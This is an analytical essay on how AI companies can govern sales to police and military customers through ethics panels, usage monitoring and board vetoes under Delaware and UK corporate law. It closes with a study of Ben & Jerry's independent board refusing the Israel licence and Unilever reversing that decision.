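A useful standard should lead two careful reviewers to the same answer on most contracts. Sansoni said ChapsVision's panel relies on OECD transparency indicators, the United Nations Charter and European rules. The Charter deals mainly with relations between states and offers little guidance on whether a police force should combine phone data with number-plate readings. European rules are more specific, but they cover many subjects. A reviewer could probably use these texts to justify either accepting or refusing the police contract, so the result would depend mostly on who sat on the panel.

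A standard based on democracy is easier to apply. Helsing refers to quantitative and qualitative guidelines for choosing customer countries, though its ethics statement doesn't set them out. But a democratic government may still misuse what it buys. Meredith Veit of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre told Sifted that selling only to democracies is not enough if companies ignore humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armies fight. Michael Putz, founder of the Austrian company Blackshark, which makes detailed 3D models of real places, objected that a democracies-only rule would rule out disaster relief and civilian protection in countries that don't fit the definition. Blackshark's ethics council assesses each case instead.

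Agris Kipurs, who founded the Latvian drone company Origin Robotics, sells to anyone for whom the company can get an export licence, because he thinks the foreign ministry understands geopolitics better than any founder. Veit replied that a licence "just reflects whether or not countries are friends". The ministry probably does know more, but it decides whether a sale suits the state, and it can approve a sale to a friendly government whose police mistreat journalists. Export licences also don't cover domestic sales.

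The proposal for Google applies its standards to the use instead of the country. The first standard, on force, requires an identifiable person to make an independent judgement about each target. A system fails the standard if it produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to assess them properly, even if an officer formally approves each one. Missile defence and similar systems are exempt.

Under the second standard, a government may not use the company's AI to profile individuals or give them risk scores from bulk data unless investigators already have specific facts about the person. Those facts cannot come from the AI's own output. Judges would have to authorise the analysis of individuals in the United States, and of American citizens and permanent residents anywhere. The rules for other people are looser, which the researcher attributed to "political and legal realities".

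The invented police contract seems to breach this standard, because the software uses bulk records to suggest people to investigate. The sales team could still argue that the contract is exempt, since the standard allows government data analysis that is public and serves "non-intelligence purposes", and ordinary policing arguably qualifies. The panel would have to decide whether an exemption for things like traffic statistics should cover a list of possible suspects.

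The police could also get around the strictest parts of the standard by naming a journalist as a suspect in a tax case and asking for analysis of her alone. The proposal forbids analysis based solely on political expression and requires any analysis to be proportionate, but the police would mention the tax case and not her articles. The wording alone wouldn't stop this, though a reviewer who knew the force's record might recognize the pretext.

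Detailed standards leave gaps, but they let the sales team predict the decision and drop a hopeless deal early. Vague standards cover more cases and are harder to evade by clever drafting, but management can more easily dismiss a refusal based on them as the reviewer's personal opinion.

Momentum's trustees must disregard the health of the business. This prevents them from approving a bad sale merely because the company needs the money, but it also prevents them from weighing a minor ethical concern against the company's possible closure.

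### Deadlines and silence

Under the proposal for Google, the panel would have ten business days to review a contract and could add another ten by issuing a written hold. If the panel did not act by the deadline, the contract could proceed. The review period would start only when the panel confirmed that it had the complete file, so the sales team could not send half the documents and wait for the deadline to pass.

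This rule protects the company from a slow panel, but management could use it to get contracts through by overloading the reviewers. To guard against this, the proposal requires at least four full-time staff and has members spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews. For seven members, that equals 1.4 full-time people. If the panel fell below four members, new contracts that needed early review would have to wait, so management would gain nothing by leaving seats empty.

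A company could instead treat silence as refusal. The police contract would then need explicit approval, which is safer for the people the police might watch. But reviewers could stop a sale without giving reasons or even reading the file, and a member's long illness could make the company lose a tender. It may be best to require explicit approval only for the riskiest contracts and let the others proceed if reviewers haven't objected by a deadline.

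ChapsVision has published no deadline for its panel. The panel met six times in 2024, which ChapsVision called exceptional, and twice more before the report appeared in July 2025. Its agendas included sensitive sales, product demonstrations, planned acquisitions and the country groups. Unless the members also decide by email or phone, they can hardly examine many contracts before signature. The export committee, part of the company's internal compliance system, meets weekly and is better placed to do so.

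### Renewals and changed uses

A mandate limited to new contracts would not cover the face-recognition module that the police bought later. According to Sansoni, ChapsVision's panel can halt a contract already under way if its scope or the customer's requests change.

To stop work lawfully, a company also needs a right to end the contract. ChapsVision's standard terms for online software, *CGV SaaS EMEA FR* (2025), allow it to terminate immediately if the customer breaches its responsible-sales policy or if the political situation changes in the country where the customer uses the product. The second clause is unusually useful because it could apply after a coup or a crackdown even if the customer had done nothing wrong. But the terms do not oblige the company to use these rights when the ethics panel objects, and a large government customer might negotiate them away.

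The company must then find out what the customer is doing. One defence founder told Sifted that enforcing limits on use is sometimes nearly impossible, and that a government can change completely during a ten-year contract. Jack Wang, an investor at the venture firm Project A, said companies struggle to confirm proper use unless they keep some access to the product after the sale.

The proposal for Google is meant to secure that access. The riskiest uses would have to run on systems that the company could monitor and suspend within 72 hours. On isolated networks that the company cannot reach, customers would receive only models for narrow jobs such as translation, with licences that expire after a year. The panel's one binding power here would be a veto over removing or weakening the monitoring, since it cannot make findings about uses it cannot see. The chief scientist and chief executive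 would still decide whether to suspend a customer.

The panel would also review all active contracts in its remit every year, and an agency would have to notify the company before sharing the AI with another part of government. If nobody treated the face-recognition order form as a new contract, the police might have the module for months before the annual review. A mandate could prevent this by listing the events that require another review, such as a new module, a new user or a renewal.

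### Recusal and secrets

The proposal gives two of the seven seats to people from the defence or public-sector business, who would have to stand aside when their own team or reporting chain had originated, negotiated or managed the contract. At least four members would have to take part in any review, and the panel would record each absence. Recusal deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but does less about the one all seven members share, which is that their reviews put their own company's income at risk. The proposal therefore forbids managers to hold a member's findings against her in pay and promotion decisions, although the chief scientist could still remove her by giving the panel a written explanation.

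ChapsVision's panel comes from outside the company, but several of its members have spent their careers working for the French state. The chair, Jean-David Levitte, was France's ambassador to Washington and to the United Nations. Such experience helps members understand intelligence work, but it could also make them more sympathetic to the French government as a customer, or wary of embarrassing a foreign government they once negotiated with. The company's public descriptions of the panel include no rule on when a member must stand aside. Momentum's trustees are barred from having financial ties to the company, but that rule would not cover a political or personal tie to a customer.

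Classified contracts create a different gap, because most reviewers are not allowed to read the file. Under the proposal for Google, two or three of the seven members would hold security clearances. They would read the secret details and give the others an unclassified summary, perhaps stating only that human control over a system was inadequate and why. If the full panel doubted the summary, it could request a second one from another cleared person, from outside the company if necessary.

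The company could not use secrecy to hide from the panel that a contract existed, which agency had signed it or what its stated purpose was. It would also have to refuse contracts whose secrecy rules prevented monitoring. This condition is demanding, and the Pentagon might well buy from a competitor instead.

The plan could also put the cleared members at legal risk. It treats their summaries as the company's own documents, outside the government's power to classify. The government might disagree, and the person who wrote the summary could lose her clearance or face prosecution. The proposal offers her a lawyer and suspends her duty to speak if that lawyer confirms a credible legal risk. Even with these protections, many people in her position would probably write less.

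### What happens to the findings

The researcher expected publicity inside the company to achieve much of what a veto would. If the panel found that the police contract breached a standard, the chief scientist or chief executive would have to fix the problem or explain in writing why the company was going ahead. The draft is inconsistent about when the explanation is due. One clause requires it before a new contract can proceed, while another, which management would prefer, allows 30 days after the decision to go ahead.

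The yearly report would give the number of findings, the number of overrides and the level of the manager responsible, but would not identify the contracts. An employee could still ask about the status of a system she was working on. If she learned that management had overridden a finding about it, the company could not require her to continue. This could make an override difficult to carry out when a project depends on a few specialists who are hard to replace. This protection would matter much less for software that needs little further work.

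If at least six of the seven members stood by a finding after reading management's explanation, they could send it to a board committee. Five would be enough for a finding about the use of force. The committee would not have to act, and the researcher included this step partly as something to give up in negotiations. Management could abolish the panel, but only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

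The public would learn little from this. One of the company's lawyers would attend every deliberation so that the company could claim legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure in court. The researcher presented this as an advantage because the company could later waive the privilege to show a court how careful it had been. But American courts are often reluctant to let a party reveal the helpful part of a privileged record and withhold the rest. Privilege would also make it hard for people harmed by a contract to learn that the panel had warned against it.

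ChapsVision publishes less about its panel's decisions than the proposal would require Google to tell its staff. For 2024, ChapsVision reported detecting no unauthorised exports or breaches of international sanctions. It says the panel contributed to changes in TAMIS and the country groups, but does not say how many contracts were referred, approved or refused. Sansoni did not give Reuters an example of a refusal, and no public record of one has been found.

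The panel may still have prevented sales, since companies rarely announce that they have turned a government away, and sales staff may avoid countries they expect the panel to reject. But a panel that approved everything would leave the same public record. ChapsVision could help outsiders tell the difference, without naming customers, by publishing how many contracts are referred, refused and halted after signature each year.

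## From one vote to a binding veto

Suppose the invented company's rules require board approval for every sale to a police force, so the ethics director does get to vote on the police contract. The board has seven members and decides by majority. She reads the whole file, finds that the sale breaches the company's standard, and votes no. If four of her colleagues vote yes, the company signs anyway.

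### How often one vote decides

Her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, only when the other six directors split three to three. Suppose each of the six votes yes with probability p, regardless of how the others vote. There are 20 ways to choose three supporters from six people, and each has probability p³(1 − p)³, so:

**chance that her vote is pivotal = 20p³(1 − p)³**

At p = 0.5 this comes to about 31%, its maximum. But few boards are as likely to reject a sale as to approve it, because management usually brings them contracts it wants to sign. The chance falls to 19% at p = 0.7 and to 1.5% at p = 0.9. If a board with p = 0.9 voted on 20 such contracts a year, her vote would be pivotal about once every three and a half years.

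Voting no may achieve even less than this suggests. Under Delaware's ordinary voting rule, the contract needs a majority of the directors present, which is four votes whether she attends and votes no or is absent and the other six vote. Her opposition makes a difference only if someone else in her seat would have voted yes.

Real directors don't vote independently, since they read the same papers from management and some owe their seats to the same founders. If four of the six other directors always vote together, the ethics director's vote never decides the outcome. If only three do, her vote can matter more often than the formula predicts. At p = 0.9, the chance that it decides the outcome is about 7%, because those three can all vote against a sale while the remaining three vote for it.

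The formula also treats her colleagues' opinions as fixed, although she would probably spend most of the meeting trying to change them. Suppose her findings about the police force lower each colleague's probability of voting yes from 0.9 to 0.7. The chance that the board refuses the contract, counting her own vote against it, then rises from under 2% to about 26%. In this example she gains far more from persuading her colleagues than from having a vote.

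She can also resign at any time under Delaware law. Her resignation might alert employees and journalists, but she can resign only once, and founders who wanted a quieter director may be relieved. Staying on and dissenting in public is harder, since directors ordinarily have to keep board business confidential. Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code, a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so she can insist on a meeting and make her colleagues hear her before they outvote her.

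### Five ways to build a veto

To stop a contract by herself, the ethics director needs a rule that changes how the company decides. The most direct is a clause in the charter, the company's founding document, that forbids the company from signing any contract listed in the clause unless she votes for it. Section 102 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a charter limit directors' powers or require the votes of more than a majority of directors for any action.

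In a 2004 takeover case published by Justia, a Delaware court relied on sections 102 and 141 to uphold a charter clause that limited Maxwell Shoe's board. The clause only governed how the board set the date that determines which shareholders can vote. Choosing customers is more central to management, so a challenger could argue that the ruling doesn't extend to limits on that choice.

A simpler clause could require all seven directors to agree. This would give the ethics director a veto, but it would also give one to every other director, including a founder who wants to hold up a sale for his own reasons.

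The charter can instead give her extra votes on particular matters. If her six colleagues have one vote each, she needs six to block a contract. Approval then takes seven of the full board's twelve votes, so her colleagues can't approve a contract without her, and she needs at least one of them to approve it. But if a colleague misses the meeting, she holds six of eleven votes and could approve a contract alone. A clause requiring her assent avoids this problem.

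As a third possibility, the board can create a committee with the ethics director as its only member, without changing the charter. The board can ordinarily dissolve the committee just as easily, so a majority that dislikes her refusal to approve a contract could take the decision back at its next meeting. The committee would therefore restrain the chief executive much more than it would restrain the board.

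The veto can also belong to a shareholder. Under section 151 of the Delaware Code, a company may issue a class of shares with special rights, even a class of one share. A charity could hold that share, and the charter could forbid listed contracts without the charity's consent. Anthropic's trust also holds a special share, but uses it to elect directors. Shareholders can generally vote as they please, so the charity would have more freedom than a director to refuse on principle. But it would know less about the contracts unless the charter gave it a right to see them.

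An outside panel like ChapsVision's is harder to fit into Delaware law. Under section 122 of the Delaware Code, a company may promise by contract not to take certain actions without the approval of named "persons or bodies", but only to a current or prospective shareholder. The company could sign the agreement with a charity that owns one share and name the panel as the body that must approve those actions. Alternatively, its charter could forbid any contract that the panel finds in breach of the standard, because section 102 allows charter terms to depend on an outside body's decision.

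British companies would put most of these rules in their articles of association, the equivalent of a charter. UK law is more accommodating to an outside panel in one respect, because section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets directors follow an agreement that restricts their future discretion, provided the company duly entered into it. The other party doesn't have to be a shareholder, so the company could sign directly with the panel's members.

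### May she refuse on principle?

Suppose that before joining the board, the ethics director promises a human rights group that she will vote against every police contract. In the UK, keeping that promise would probably breach her duties. The government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* state that directors must not "fetter the future exercise of their discretion" except under an agreement made by the company or under its constitution, which includes its articles. But the company could ban police sales in its articles, and she could then apply the ban to every such contract.

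A private promise would also be risky under Delaware law. A director who makes up her mind before reading the file has not properly informed herself, and one who votes as an outside group wishes will struggle to show loyalty to the company. A director can safely say she is sceptical of police contracts, as long as she remains willing to change her mind.

In an agreement under section 122, a company may promise how its directors will act, but this doesn't cancel the directors' duties to shareholders. Gad Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), a law review article on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that those duties may sometimes require directors to break such an agreement. The company would then be liable for the breach like any other party to a contract.

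An ordinary company may generally refuse lawful, profitable work if its directors believe that refusing serves its long-term interests. Weiss explains that a shareholder who sued over the refusal would normally have to overcome the business judgment rule by showing that the directors acted in bad faith or made a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's assets. Such suits are also rare at start-ups, because investors who take founders to court risk losing future deals.

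The UK standard also gives directors considerable discretion. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a director must act in the way she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members. She must consider the long-term consequences of a decision, its effect on the community and the company's reputation for high standards. The test depends on what she honestly believes, so a court wouldn't normally ask whether refusing the police contract was the best choice.

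Her position is weaker if she writes in the minutes that the sale would benefit shareholders in every respect but that she is refusing because it is wrong. Some scholars whom Weiss cites think the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth is practically unenforceable unless directors openly admit to ignoring it. Such a note would come close to that admission. Weiss cites Robert Miller for the opposing view. A Delaware charter can protect a director from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

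Members of an outside panel who decide on contracts in the board's place could owe duties much like those of directors. Section 141 allows a charter to transfer the board's powers to other people, but the duties attached to those powers go with them. If the panel only advises, the directors keep the duties. Its advice can still make a refusal easier to defend, because the law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care.

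### What public benefit status adds

At a public benefit corporation, the ethics director could write the same note with much less risk, because the duty to balance interests lets her openly accept a lower profit. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, if she has no conflict of interest, failing to balance these interests properly doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says otherwise.

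The closest UK equivalent is a purpose clause. According to LexBlog, a company can include aims other than its shareholders' benefit in its constitution, and its directors must try to achieve them. An AI company could make protecting people from unlawful surveillance one of its purposes. But like public benefit status, such a clause doesn't give any one director a veto.

Weiss doubts that public benefit status adds much, because ordinary directors already have a lot of freedom. Anthropic took the opposite view when it announced its trust, arguing in a passage he quotes that the main mechanisms of corporate law "push directors to prioritize the financial interests of stockholders". The Not For Private Gain group thought a public benefit corporation's obligation to its mission was "toothless in practice". Weiss largely agrees that shareholders are unlikely to enforce it, but replies that a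 private company can write much stronger controls into its charter or agreements, whatever its legal form.

Weiss is probably right about a single refusal, since a plausible business reason will normally satisfy a court. A permanent veto is harder to defend because the board must justify giving one person the power to refuse profitable contracts for years, before it knows what those contracts will be. Weiss concedes that shareholders who care mainly about profit might challenge such powers, though he expects most challenges to fail. Public benefit status helps most here, because the board can argue that the veto serves a purpose already in the charter.

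Weiss objects more broadly to giving outsiders control. He distinguishes conflict costs, the harm caused when decision-makers have bad incentives, from competence costs, the harm caused when they misjudge the risks. An independent director reduces conflict costs, but she usually knows less about the technology than the founders. If she also distrusts them, she may assume their reassurances are self-serving and block a harmless product.

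This objection seems weaker for customer contracts than for model releases. Weiss himself gives the example of software that chooses music for listeners, where the technology may be simple but its social effects are hard to judge. Founders have little advantage in judging such effects. The police contract is similar, because the hard question is what the police will do with the software, and a director who knows the country may judge that better than an engineer. But founders would still have an advantage in judging a sale that depends on whether technical safeguards work.

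Weiss also warns that a director with a valid veto may still give way if she thinks refusing would ruin the company, because AI start-ups depend on investors and big technology companies for money and computing power. Independent control can also make investors demand a lower share price. He expects famous founders to have enough bargaining power to avoid much of this cost, but typical start-ups not to.

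### When the company signs anyway

Even a valid veto may not cancel a contract. The chief executive might sign the police contract after the ethics director vetoes it, or a regional manager might sign it because nobody told him about the rule. The police may have dealt with the company honestly and not known that anyone objected.

UK law strongly favours the customer. Under section 40 of *A company's capacity and related matters*, if the customer acts in good faith, limits in the articles don't restrict the directors' power to bind the company or authorise others to do so. The customer doesn't have to ask about such limits, and a court will presume good faith unless someone proves otherwise. Even knowing that the directors have exceeded their powers isn't enough on its own to show bad faith. Sending every customer a copy of the articles would therefore do little to protect the veto.

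English courts have applied this rule to directors who broke their company's articles. Mondaq's *have faith a high court ruling on directors authority* describes a case in which directors registered a shareholder although the articles gave them no power to do so. The High Court upheld the registration because nobody disputed the shareholder's good faith. An outside customer, who has less reason to know the articles, seems to deserve at least as much protection.

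In Delaware, under section 124, a contract isn't invalid merely because the company lacked the power to make it. If instead the signer lacked authority, agency law normally binds the company when its own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe the signer had it. Most customers would expect a chief executive to be able to sign a software contract. A customer who knew about the veto would have a weaker claim than in the UK, so telling customers about it is more useful in Delaware.

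A late refusal can also put the company in breach. Suppose the ethics director learns in the second year of a contract that the police have added face recognition, and the company switches it off. The police bought that module under a valid order form and never agreed to her veto. Unless the contract allows the company to withdraw the module, the police may be able to claim damages, including the extra cost of buying a replacement.

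### Signature, approval and suspension

The easiest protection is to make an unauthorised signature difficult. For listed customers, the company's signing system could withhold the final document until the ethics director has entered her approval, and engineers could wait to see that approval before giving the customer access to the software. These controls would prevent most accidental breaches. A determined chief executive could still sign on paper, but she couldn't later claim not to have known about the rule.

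The company can also put the veto in the customer contract, with a clause that the agreement takes effect only when the ethics director has approved it in writing. Because the police would have accepted this condition, they would have no binding contract until she approved. The clause should prevent management from waiving the condition and should cover order forms, or the police could still buy face recognition without her approval. Some customers will dislike the uncertainty, especially in a tender, but a short deadline for her decision would reduce it.

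For contracts already under way, a right to suspend the service is less drastic than a right to terminate. Short terms without automatic renewal also help. If the police contract lasts one year instead of three, the ethics director can refuse the next one without causing a breach.

Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional example to show how hard it can be to apply a suspension right. A British defence organisation urgently buys Raven Assist, an AI tool that sorts sensor data. The supplier's terms forbid using it to select or guide lethal force, and the supplier can suspend the service if the customer breaches them. A contractor later connects the tool to another system, and the tool's results become one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a human made the decision, while the supplier thinks the use is too close to targeting. Both positions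 are reasonable, and the contract doesn't clearly settle the dispute.

The law firm therefore recommends technical controls for any restriction that matters to the supplier. The company could limit who uses the tool, log how they use it and require approval before anyone connects it to another system. These controls would also give an ethics director evidence of a breach. She would still have to decide when suspension was justified, because by then soldiers might depend on the tool for their safety. The best time to agree on such limits is before signing, partly because procurement rules often restrict later changes to public contracts.

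A workable clause would let the ethics director suspend one function, such as face recognition, before stopping the whole service. It would list the events that allow her to act, give the customer a short time to respond except in emergencies, and stop the fees for the suspended function. A police force is more likely to accept this than a general right to switch everything off on ethical grounds. Management would also have less reason to resist her, since most of the $4 million a year would keep coming in.

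### Who could sue to enforce the veto

The people under surveillance, who cannot sue under the balancing rule, also have no right under these company laws to enforce a veto. In the UK, a member of the company, normally a shareholder, can ask a court to stop directors from exceeding their powers. The member must act before the contract binds the company, because section 40 bars proceedings over anything the company is already legally obliged to do. Directors who exceeded their powers may still be liable to the company, but this wouldn't end the contract.

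A Delaware shareholder may have more time. If a contract exceeds the company's own power, section 124 lets a shareholder seek a court order against it even after it is signed. The court can set the contract aside if every party to it is before the court and the result would be fair, but bringing a foreign police force into a Delaware court might be difficult. The court may award the customer compensation for its losses, but not for expected profits. The charter should also state that the company itself has no power to make listed contracts without approval, because section 124 may not help if the clause only limits what its officers may sign.

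The company could also sue the officer or director responsible, and Delaware's attorney general could ask a court to stop unauthorised business. Neither is likely to happen quickly, because management would be reluctant to sue its own chief executive and the attorney general would first have to learn about the contract. If the veto is based on a shareholder agreement under section 122, the shareholder who signed it could sue for breach. A suit over a clear veto should also be exempt from the minimum shareholding required for suits over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance competing interests.

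Neither section 124 nor section 40 gives an ethics director the right to sue merely because she sits on the board. The simplest solution is for her to own one share, which would let her sue as a shareholder but is too small a stake to affect her judgement. In the UK she would also need time to reach a court, so the rules should bar anyone from signing a contract for, say, ten working days after she refuses it.

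## Ben and Jerry's: an independent board refuses a licence and the owner reverses it

The closest documented case of independent directors blocking a commercial contract comes from Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker in Vermont. In 2021 its independent directors refused to renew a licence to make and sell the company's ice cream in Israel. Unilever, the consumer-goods group that owns Ben & Jerry's, objected and gave the licensee permanent rights a year later. The independent directors held most of the board's seats and could together stop a licence, though no single director had a veto.

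### The 2000 merger agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978. By 1999 its share price had fallen to about half its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. The board had insisted that any buyer accept the company's social mission and an independent board to protect it. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) explains that Unilever's willingness to accept these terms set it apart from other bidders.

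The table summarises how the merger documents divided power. It draws on van den Hoek and on Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), which uses the case as a warning about AI companies.

| Matter | Independent directors | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Nine of eleven | Two, including the chief executive's |
| Choosing directors | Picked the candidates for their own nine seats each year | Had to elect those candidates |
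| Removing an independent director | Only a majority of them could request it | No power to remove one alone |
| Chief executive | A right to be consulted | Appointed and removed the chief executive |
| Licences and trademarks | A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from doing anything it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity" | No listed power |
| Everything else | Oversight of the social mission and charitable gifts | Finance, operations and all powers not given to the board |

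For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, it objected that the closure would violate the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan. The agreement left operational decisions such as factory closures to Unilever, so the directors apparently had more influence than their written powers gave them while relations were good.

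### The refusal

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In 2019, after several years of pressure from activists, a special committee of Ben & Jerry's began to examine the human rights implications of the West Bank sales. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there, and an amendment that October limited Zinger's licence to "the State of Israel". He kept selling in the West Bank. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on their location.

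In May 2021 the board decided that selling in the West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. On 19 July Ben & Jerry's told Zinger that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022, and published the decision on its website. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added to the published statement that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board could stop a licence but did not control the staff who announced the decision. It then told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

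Ben & Jerry's avoided cancelling the licence early by letting it expire, but it announced its refusal to renew 17 months in advance, which gave opponents plenty of time to act.

Opponents saw the refusal as a boycott of Israel. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In Israel, two class actions accused Ben & Jerry's of illegal discrimination, and the competition authority investigated whether the refusal broke the conditions under which it had approved the 2000 merger. In the United States, Zinger sued Ben & Jerry's and Unilever for breach of contract. Investors also sued Unilever for misleading them about the dispute, but a court dismissed that suit because they had not shown the required intent.

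### How much the refusal cost Unilever

The largest estimates appear in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article about Fried and Reiter's paper. It reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement, and that state pension funds sold holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried and Reiter themselves describe a smaller fall of almost $10 billion over a very short period, and note that Unilever published disappointing results at around the same time.

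Those results probably explain most of the early fall. On 22 July, three days after the announcement, Unilever's shares dropped by as much as 6%. The Business Insider headline that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the drop to rising commodity prices and a weaker outlook for profit margins. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% drop comes to about $9 billion, nearly the whole loss they report.

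Gioino puts the fall over the first week at 8%, or about $12 billion. Subtracting the drop on 22 July leaves roughly $3 billion for everything else that week, including the licence dispute and any movement in the wider market. This estimate is crude, because on 22 July the shares may have partly recovered before the close and some investors may have sold because of Israel. Even so, $3 billion would be about nine times what Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's in 2000.

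The longer-term figures are weaker evidence. Gioino writes that the shares were down more than a fifth after six months. On the same starting value, that would be a loss of over $30 billion, which doesn't match her range of $20 billion to $26 billion. She may have used different dates for the two figures. The six months also run into January 2022, when Unilever's failed bid for the consumer-health business of the drug maker GSK became public. That month the fund manager Terry Smith called Unilever's preoccupation with social issues "ludicrous" and said it came at the expense of performance. His criticism suggests that the dispute did some lasting damage to Unilever's reputation among investors, but it doesn't show how much of the fall the dispute caused. Estimating that would at least require comparing Unilever's shares with those of similar companies on the same days.

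The almost $1 billion in state divestments took no cash from Unilever, because when a pension fund sells shares, another investor buys them. Such sales can lower the share price, but these holdings were less than 1% of Unilever's market value. New York's fund, for example, held $111 million of Unilever stock.

Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, resigned during the dispute. They cite a Reuters article on his departure whose headline mentioned the "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. That investor, Nelson Peltz, had advised Jope in late 2021 to end the boycott, so the licence may have contributed to the resignation. But Peltz's fund looks for underperforming companies and would have had other reasons to pressure Jope.

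### How Unilever reversed the decision

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to run the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the West Bank. He received the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. He no longer needed a licence that the independent directors could refuse to renew.

The board voted five to two to sue Unilever, with both of Unilever's representatives against. It filed the suit on 5 July, after the transfer had closed, and argued that Unilever had given away control of a brand the board was responsible for protecting under the merger agreement. The parties had agreed in that contract that a breach would cause irreparable harm and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. The federal court in New York still refused an injunction in August because it considered the claimed harm too speculative.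 The two sides settled in December, so no court has decided whether the transfer broke the agreement.

The agreement's wording nevertheless helps explain how Unilever could do this. The board's power over licences applied to actions "by the CEO", but Unilever made the transfer itself as part of settling a lawsuit. The agreement also gave Unilever authority over finance and operations, along with any power not assigned to the board. Settling a costly lawsuit and selling a foreign business could easily count as financial decisions. The board's best counterargument was probably a clause that forbade Unilever to do anything that might prevent the board from fulfilling its obligations, but that clause was too general to stop the transfer in advance.

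Van den Hoek identifies a deeper flaw in the agreement, which gave different people control of the social mission, the brand and the business as if they were separate. A licence involves all three, and the agreement had no procedure for deciding whose authority came first. A contract to sell AI to a police force would raise the same problem, because an ethics director could call it an ethical matter while management called it an ordinary sale.

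She also doubts that the agreement's social promises were enforceable. For example, Unilever and Ben & Jerry's had agreed to develop measures of social performance together in good faith. A court can enforce a ban on signing a particular contract much more easily than a promise to cooperate.

A better clause would have applied to Unilever and its other companies as well as the chief executive. It would have covered sales, transfers and legal settlements as well as licences, and required Unilever to notify the board before closing any such deal, so that the directors had time to go to court. Without these terms, if a subsidiary refused to renew a software contract with a police force, its parent company could sell the police the software outright.

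### Whether the board exceeded its mandate

Fried and Reiter argue that the refusal fell outside the board's mandate. The merger agreement let the social mission evolve only in ways consistent with its history, which they say concerned sustainability, support for non-profits, charitable giving, and opposition to genetically modified ingredients and a growth hormone used on dairy cows. The company's articles also describe its mission as "nonpartisan", and Ben & Jerry's had promised in 2000 to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

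The board claimed that its primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand gave it the right to refuse. The mission statement that van den Hoek quotes supports this claim more than Fried and Reiter allow. It refers to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities" and to seeking nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice. The company had also campaigned on contested subjects under Unilever's ownership. In 2017 it stopped selling two scoops of the same flavour in Australia to protest against the country's ban on same-sex marriage. Unilever initially said it had always recognised the board's right to decide on the social mission.

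The board's stronger legal argument relied on the clause about the brand, because it specifically mentioned licensing. Under that clause, a majority only had to reasonably judge that renewing the licence would be inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. A judge could accept that customers who bought the ice cream partly for its politics would object to sales in the settlements, without deciding whether the company's historical mission covered the conflict. But the judge could also find it unreasonable to treat decades-old sales as a new threat to the brand.

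Fried and Reiter's second criticism is that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Zinger went from a temporary licence to permanent rights. They infer, partly from the activism of the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, that the directors wanted to leave Israel altogether, but the board's formal decision concerned only the West Bank. Either way the refusal failed, because Zinger could keep selling in both Israel and the West Bank. The directors gained at most some distance from his sales, because he did not get the English trademarks.

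Van den Hoek believes the transfer protected Unilever by limiting further divestment. But the protection was incomplete. According to Unilever, at least nine states still listed the company or Ben & Jerry's as boycotting Israel in March 2025, nearly three years after the transfer.

### The owner takes control of the board

The conflict continued after the 2022 settlement. Unilever had agreed to pay $5 million in two instalments to humanitarian and human rights groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Under a later amendment, it would also spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or direct help for almond farmers. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had withheld payments, blocked the company's statements about Gaza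 and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims.

In March 2025 the board added a claim that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the social mission. The board also said Unilever had failed to consult it properly. Unilever replied that it had tried several times to discuss Stever's position with the board, and later said he had resigned voluntarily. Whoever is right, a duty to consult couldn't protect Stever, because Unilever could replace him once it had listened to the board in good faith.

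Unilever also controlled the funding of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that received about $5 million a year from the company. The foundation lost this funding in 2025 after Unilever accused its trustees of resisting an audit. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) reports that the charity will suspend operations at the end of December 2026 unless a court rules in its favour.

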